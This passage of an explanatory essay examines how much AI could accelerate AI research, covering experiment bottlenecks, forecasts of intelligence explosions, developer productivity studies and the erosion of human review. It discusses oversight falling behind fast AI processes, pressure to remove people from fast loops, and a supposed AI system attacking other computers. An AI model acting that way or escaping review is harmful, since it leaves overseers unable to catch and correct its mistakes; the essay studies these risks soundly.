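- It could simulate how a drug attaches to a protein. It couldn't simulate a whole mouse, because that would require the rates of thousands of chemical reactions that nobody has measured.
- It could learn more from each test, for instance by looking for early signs of slower ageing in the blood. Somebody would first have to show that those signs predict a longer life, which means waiting for some mice to die.
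- It could start with old mice. In 2009, researchers reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice that first received it at 600 days old.

If these methods reduced the search to two rounds of one year each, it would go about ten times as fast. Nearly all of that gain would come from fewer and shorter tests. Kelly seems right that the mouse tests would still limit how fast the search could go, but he leaves out how much a good experimenter can change the number of mice and the time they need to live.

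Software testing is much easier to speed up. If a payment program fails only on 29 February, a programmer can set the computer's clock to that date or read the code to find the mistake, instead of waiting for a leap year. Sandberg points out that the testing time needed to find a fault usually grows in proportion to its rarity, and that more testers can share the work. If a program fails about once in 1,000 hours, one copy should take about six weeks to show the fault, while 1,000 copies running at once should take about an hour. But if the fault depends on how customers respond to a new payment screen, the company has to wait for customers.

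AI research falls between these two examples. Training a model is a computation, so researchers can repeat it exactly and copy it as often as they like. But nobody can predict the result by reading the code, and an exact simulation of a training run is another training run. Thinking saves time mainly by showing which runs aren't worth doing.

AI may also help with only some parts of the program. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to contribute most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less to new network designs. Suppose two processes each use half of a program's computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 1,000. The total falls by only about half, because the other process hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI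 can improve the remaining part.

### Human approval

People often have to approve the next step as well. Suppose researchers work for ten days, and a manager then takes a day to check the result and decide what to do next. If an AI system replaces the researchers but not the manager, the process can become at most 11 times as fast.

The real limit could be lower, because a faster system gives the manager more to check. If checking a piece of work takes 5% of the time a human would need to do it, one full-time reviewer can keep up with an AI working at 20 times human speed. At s = 1,000, the company would need 50 reviewers for each AI worker, or a single reviewer could check only about one result in 50.

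Sandberg describes two problems that arise when a process runs faster than the people responsible for it. He calls them cybernetic gaps and ethical gaps.

A cybernetic gap is a difference in speed between a process and whatever controls it. Someone who steers a boat with a long delay keeps turning too far and then overcorrecting, so the boat swings from side to side. Delay also lets problems grow. If a fault in an automated system doubles in size every four hours, a supervisor who checks once a day may find it 64 times as large as at the previous check. The gap closes if the controls speed up by the same amount as the process.

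An ethical gap is a mismatch between how fast a process runs and how long people need to decide what it should do. Faster controls don't close it, because the slow part is human deliberation. In Sandberg's example, as a drone's systems get faster, its pilot becomes the slowest part and makes the whole system perform worse, but acting with moral responsibility takes time. The pilot may get the blame for both slow reactions and bad decisions.

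He gives a similar example from nuclear strategy. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves just enough time for a telephone call. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes about five minutes, so the two governments would have almost no time to discuss an accidental launch.

### Accepting delay or deciding without humans

An operator can keep people in charge by making the process wait for them. Governments can also require this, and Sandberg mentions deliberate delays on stock exchanges as a way to prevent trading too fast for people to follow. But an operator that waits may fall behind one that doesn't. Sandberg cites a model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, in which safety work slows each team down. In the model, competition tends to produce an unsafe system, and the danger increases when the teams can see one another's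 progress.

The other choice is to automate the decision. Stock exchanges have circuit-breakers, which halt trading when prices or volumes cross a limit that people set in advance. They act in time, but only on the kinds of events their designers anticipated. Sandberg warns that they may let other dangers through while giving a false sense of security. A fast AI supervisor could respond to a wider range of events, but people would have to make sure it had the aims they wanted, and it would be as hard to follow as the system it supervised.

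Some decisions can wait more safely than others. A hasty choice can permanently remove options, for instance by releasing information that nobody can take back, and people will often know more if they decide later. But delay is dangerous when the present situation is itself risky. Someone who discovers that an AI system is attacking other computers should switch it off without waiting for the weekly meeting, so it makes sense to agree on emergency actions beforehand.

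Human review also slows some loops more than others. If a new model takes 90 days to train, a week of review lengthens the cycle by about 8%, or less if the reviewers start before training ends. If an AI agent can rewrite its own tools in an hour, a one-day review makes each cycle 25 times as long. Companies will therefore be most tempted to remove people from the fastest loops, where there is the least time to notice a mistake before the next change builds on it. A company could let the agent edit its tools freely for a day and then review all 24 changes together, keeping the previous day's version as a backup. The agent would lose about half of its working time, and the reviewers could still undo a bad change to the tools, but not anything the agent had done with them outside the company.

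## Estimates and measurements of the overall acceleration

No AI company yet has researchers who all think dozens of times faster than people, so forecasters have estimated how fast one would progress by comparing imaginary companies, interviewing AI researchers and building simulations. Most of their estimates fall between 2 and 30 times the present pace. Other researchers have measured the effects of current AI tools on software developers, and those effects are much smaller.

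### Three imaginary companies

In the online essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three AI companies. All three get the same total computing power, equal to 10 million NVIDIA H100 chips running for a year. They differ in how many people they employ, how good those people are and how long they have to think.

| Company | Employees | Time to think | Quality of the staff |
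|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | Nobody above the median at a leading AI company |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | The usual mixture at a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research, so it does 50 years of thinking in one calendar year.

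Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. That would make NormalCorp's progress at least 10 times faster than SlowCorp's. If moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp helps at least as much, full automation would also make progress in algorithms at least 10 times faster, and their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why having fewer, slower researchers would slow a company so much when having more, faster ones would hardly help it.

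Only part of the 50-fold gain in time comes from faster thinking. Working round the clock accounts for a factor of 3, and better coordination and sharing work with weaker models account for some of the rest. Thinking speed therefore contributes a factor of at most 17, which is within the range that the token rates of 2026 suggest for language models.

The workforce grows fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 50-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these numbers to allow for the stepping-on-toes effect. They assume λ = 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, so each increase roughly triples progress. On those figures, AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much effective thinking as NormalCorp, before counting its better staff. A guess of 20 therefore assumes that the company loses most of the benefit, mainly because its researchers must share the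 same chips.

Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a similar answer. With their central values, thinking 50 times faster makes research 7.1 times faster, and a workforce 50 times larger makes it 3.2 times faster, for a combined speedup of 23 times. If thinking speed rises only 17-fold, the speedup from faster thinking falls from 7.1 to about 4.

### Whether scaling up mirrors scaling down

The comparison works only if today's companies are not at a special point beyond which more thinking stops helping. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why they might be at such a point. People need time to get started, so a company may achieve more than 50 times as much in a year as in a week. A few excellent researchers may also produce most of the important ideas, and NormalCorp already has those researchers.

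Another objection is that much faster thinking may help little without more computing. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly help. The table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula for combining thinking and computing to estimate this effect, with equal weight on the two inputs and computing held constant.

| σ | Research speed with 100 times the thinking | Research speed with a hundredth of the thinking |
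|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 1/50 |
| 0.83 | 6.0× | 1/17 |
| 1 | 10× | 1/10 |
| 2.58 | 35× | 1/2.8 |

Gains and losses are symmetric only when σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, a company would be badly hurt by losing most of its thinking but would gain little from having far more. Someone could therefore consistently expect SlowCorp to fail and AutomatedCorp to disappoint.

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's balance between researchers and chips is special. The computing available to AI researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, without making either people or chips useless. Companies also can't hire humans who think much faster, so they haven't freely chosen how much thinking goes into their research. This is decent evidence against a very low σ. But researchers had 12 years to adapt to the extra computing, whereas SlowCorp must adapt at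 once to having about 650,000 chips per employee and only a week to work, which is too short for an ordinary training run.

Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore practical difficulties of that kind, which is hard because the whole method relies on intuition. A company that had always had few people and many chips would have automated more of its experiments and designed much shorter training runs. It would probably fall less far behind NormalCorp than SlowCorp seems to, and the reverse comparison would then imply a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. On the other hand, AutomatedCorp would have 50 subjective years to change its methods.

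Their last argument imagines aliens who think 50 times slower than humans but have as many chips. These aliens could doubt that faster researchers would help, for all the same reasons humans do. Since humans don't know where they stand on the scale either, Greenblatt and Lifland think the jump from alien to human speed and the jump from human speed to faster researchers should look about equally large. The argument holds only as long as nobody has better information. If a company doubled its researchers' thinking speed and found that its chips were already the limit, the comparison with the aliens would no longer be a good guide.

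### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a similar scenario. In it, 30 AI copies replace each employee of a company, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so the company has 900 times as much thinking. The copies run on their own chips, and the company's computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at the usual rate.

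The interviewers asked each researcher to recall a large project and estimate how much faster the copies would have finished it. They then asked how long the copies would take to make several years of ordinary AI progress.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one project | Ordinary progress, and the time the copies would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 |
| 2 | 2× to 10× | 5 years in 1.5 |
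| 3 | 8× to 11×, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 |
| 4 | 10× | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 |

Forethought summarises the answers as 2 to 20 times the present pace, although the first researcher's three-year estimate is only 1.5 times. The fourth researcher expects the speed-up to fall from 10 times over the first three years of progress to about 3 times over ten years, while the fifth expects it to grow.

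Most interviewees said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting in a queue for chips, so extra thinking would not produce an enormous speed-up. Small tests would help only where their results carried over to larger models. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers works with GPT-3 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2. Researchers working on robotics and fusion reactors would also need data from the physical world. One interviewee worried that the copies would spend their time reviewing one another's code.

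The researchers disagreed most about how much better the experiments could become. One thought that eliminating bugs would make the experimental work go 5% faster, but others thought it might go five times faster. Estimates for better-designed experiments ranged just as widely. One researcher thought competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could, while another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest and that better choices would find more of them.

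These are guesses from a small group of researchers whom the interviewers found through their own contacts. Forethought thinks the group best represents researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, when the researchers had little experience of AI systems doing research. Their answers don't separate speed from the number of copies, because the interviewers didn't ask separately about 900 copies at human speed and one copy at 900 times human speed.

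### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's simulation, by Davidson and Houlden, starts from the same scenario. It begins when AI can do all of a company's AI research and holds the company's computing power constant. Three main parameters determine the outcome.

| Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Doublings of software for each doubling of research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
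| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden averaged the interview answers and got an immediate speed-up of about 5 times overall. Since they credit software with half of recent AI progress and extra computing with the other half, software alone would have to improve 10 times faster to produce that result. The interviewed researchers' estimates for separate causes, such as fewer bugs, implied a speed-up of 28 times. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, thought they would make 40% slower progress with a tenth of the computing, from which the forecasters calculated a speed-up of 21 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value of 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements by then.

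The second parameter, r, combines the fishing-out and stepping-on-toes effects with the limit on experiments. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The best data, on image recognition, suggest 1.4. Davidson and Houlden double this because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements such as fine-tuning. They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can't look for easy discoveries on larger machines, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen by 2030. Each adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the evidence hardly settles whether progress would accelerate.

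Davidson and Houlden base the third parameter on a comparison with the brain. They assume that a human expert's brain does about 10²⁴ calculations in 30 years of learning, and that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that AI training could become between a hundred and a million times more efficient before it matched the brain. They guess that better data and learning methods could add another 4 to 10 powers of ten beyond that. Their list of possible gains came to as many as 14 powers of ten, but they lowered the upper limit to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains twice.

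Thousands of runs with different values gave these probabilities:

| AI progress at the recent rate | Squeezed into one year or less | Squeezed into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

AI took three years to progress from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to reach OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before answering. Davidson and Houlden think that fitting 30 years of progress into one year would require a fundamentally new approach to AI or implausibly large gains in efficiency.

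With the middle values in their formula, nearly all of the acceleration comes from the initial jump in speed. Software had been doubling every three months, so an immediate eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to 11 days. Feedback then shortens it to slightly under 10 days after eight doublings, after which progress slows as software nears its limits. About 26 doublings fit into the first year instead of the usual four. That amounts to six and a half years of software progress, or a little over three years of overall AI progress. For the pace to double after five doublings, as in their version with shorter training runs, r would have to be about 3.

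In this simulation, speed rises much less than the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Greenblatt that six years of progress might turn 30,000 researchers at s = 30 into 30 million at s = 120, with each one also much more capable. This would be an intelligence explosion in which the number of researchers grows a thousandfold but their speed only fourfold.

The simulation leaves out pauses for safety work, legal checks or helping people understand what the AI has done, any of which would slow progress. Continuing to buy chips would speed it up. Davidson and Houlden call the model a rough calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

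### What the CSET workshop could not settle

A simulation that assumes full automation from the start can't show whether full automation will happen. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on that question in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that the participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

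| Picture | What happens as AI does more of the research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | AI overcomes each obstacle in turn, and productivity rises 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but improvements become too hard to find and progress levels off early |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it can't do set the pace |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do |

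Davidson and Houlden's simulation can produce either the explosion or the fizzle, depending on r. It excludes the other two scenarios because it begins after AI has replaced every researcher.

Each side at the workshop could explain away evidence for the other. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected rapid progress blamed poor software tools and thought the models would soon catch up. Similarly, when AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect rapid progress see a sign that it is speeding up, while sceptics see a sign that the easy tasks are running out. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not be enough to detect an intelligence explosion, or rule one out, in advance.

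The participants still wanted better data, particularly on the hardest parts of research. Toner and colleagues arranged research tasks in four levels: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting strategy. They found several tests of AI for the first level, a few for the second, and none for the other two. We might therefore see little sign of progress on the hardest tasks until shortly before AI could do all of them.

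At the workshop, a successful machine-learning researcher said that AI models could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. This anecdote may not reflect the typical speedup, because he picked the tasks and would naturally remember the ones that went well.

### One company's attempt to double its output

Measurements of software work are more reliable than anecdotes, but a count of finished work doesn't isolate the effect of serial speed. A programmer may finish more work because the AI answers quickly, because several instances run at once, or because the AI knows something the programmer would have had to look up.

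*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and colleagues normally review it before accepting it. Developers had no token limit on the company's AI coding tools.

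The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But some of that increase would have happened without AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect, because it grew the longer people used the tools. Developers' output had risen by about 50% after three months and had doubled after nine. The gain from adopting AI was about 12% in older parts of the company's code, compared with 44% in newer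 parts.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Neither figure measures how useful the extra software was.

The company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. This avoided some of the delay that human approval can cause, but people looked less closely at what they approved.

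A similar decline has occurred elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. Reviewers wrote roughly half as many comments per 1,000 lines as in early 2024. AI use was traceable in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period, but comments became rarer on the others too. Some of those may have contained unlabelled AI code, or reviewers may have had less time for everything.

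### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied over 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It measured commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%.

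Much less of this extra code reached users. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the developers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

If coding became 2.8 times as fast but releases became only 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that about 64% of the work behind a release stayed at its old speed. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means the two are even harder to substitute for each other than under Amdahl's law, where the elasticity is 0.5.

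An AI company might do better, because it doesn't need customers to adopt an experiment before it can learn from the result. It would still have to choose the experiment, wait for chips and check the findings. The low elasticity also comes from a period when people did the work around the coding. If AI learned to test and release software too, more of the code could end up in finished products, even at the same coding speed.

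### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI companies report larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these figures, including one from a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Technical workers in the survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a self-assessed gain of roughly 4 times in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Its engineers also added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an AI can write a long program where a short one would do. People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In an earlier trial that He and colleagues cite, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI.

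A large gain in productivity isn't enough to keep the loop accelerating, because each improvement must also lead to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues check this condition in three steps:

1. Better algorithms make models more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI built from many benchmark scores, algorithms that are 2.7 times as efficient raise a model by about 6.5 points.
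2. More capable models make research more productive. From self-reported gains since the launch of coding agents, they calculate roughly 9% per point.
3. More research produces better algorithms. They assume that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, because both have recently tripled each year.

For progress to accelerate without more staff or chips, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. At 9%, a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms makes research only about 1.8 times as productive. The next improvement is therefore smaller, and the feedback loop fades unless something else sustains it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but note that the effect per point has been rising.

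Their estimate depends heavily on the third step. They take the threefold yearly gain in efficiency from a study of the first stage of training, but another estimate, which covers all stages, is tenfold. Using the tenfold figure would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the present 9% would then be enough. The threshold would instead rise if research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, because each unit of effort would then have been producing less. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

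The loop could also speed up AI research without much effect elsewhere, if models improved slowly at jobs that need scarce real-world data. Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about this too. Some thought that an AI able to do all AI research would soon be able to do most other work, while others expected each new field to require costly data collection.

A visible jump in the pace of progress would not reliably show that the loop had become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one used for epidemics, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements compound when the number is above 1. This can happen while progress still looks slow, just as an epidemic can begin with a few cases. Progress can also be rapid when the number is below 1,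 for example because companies are buying many more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. A similar trial could measure the effect of serial speed. OpenAI already offers GPT-5.6 Sol at two speeds, so a company could randomly assign research teams to the fast or the standard version and give both groups the same number of tokens and the same computing power for experiments. If the fast teams finished equally good work in half the time, thinking speed would have been the main limit. If they finished only slightly sooner, most of their time would have gone to experiments, meetings and reading the model's output.
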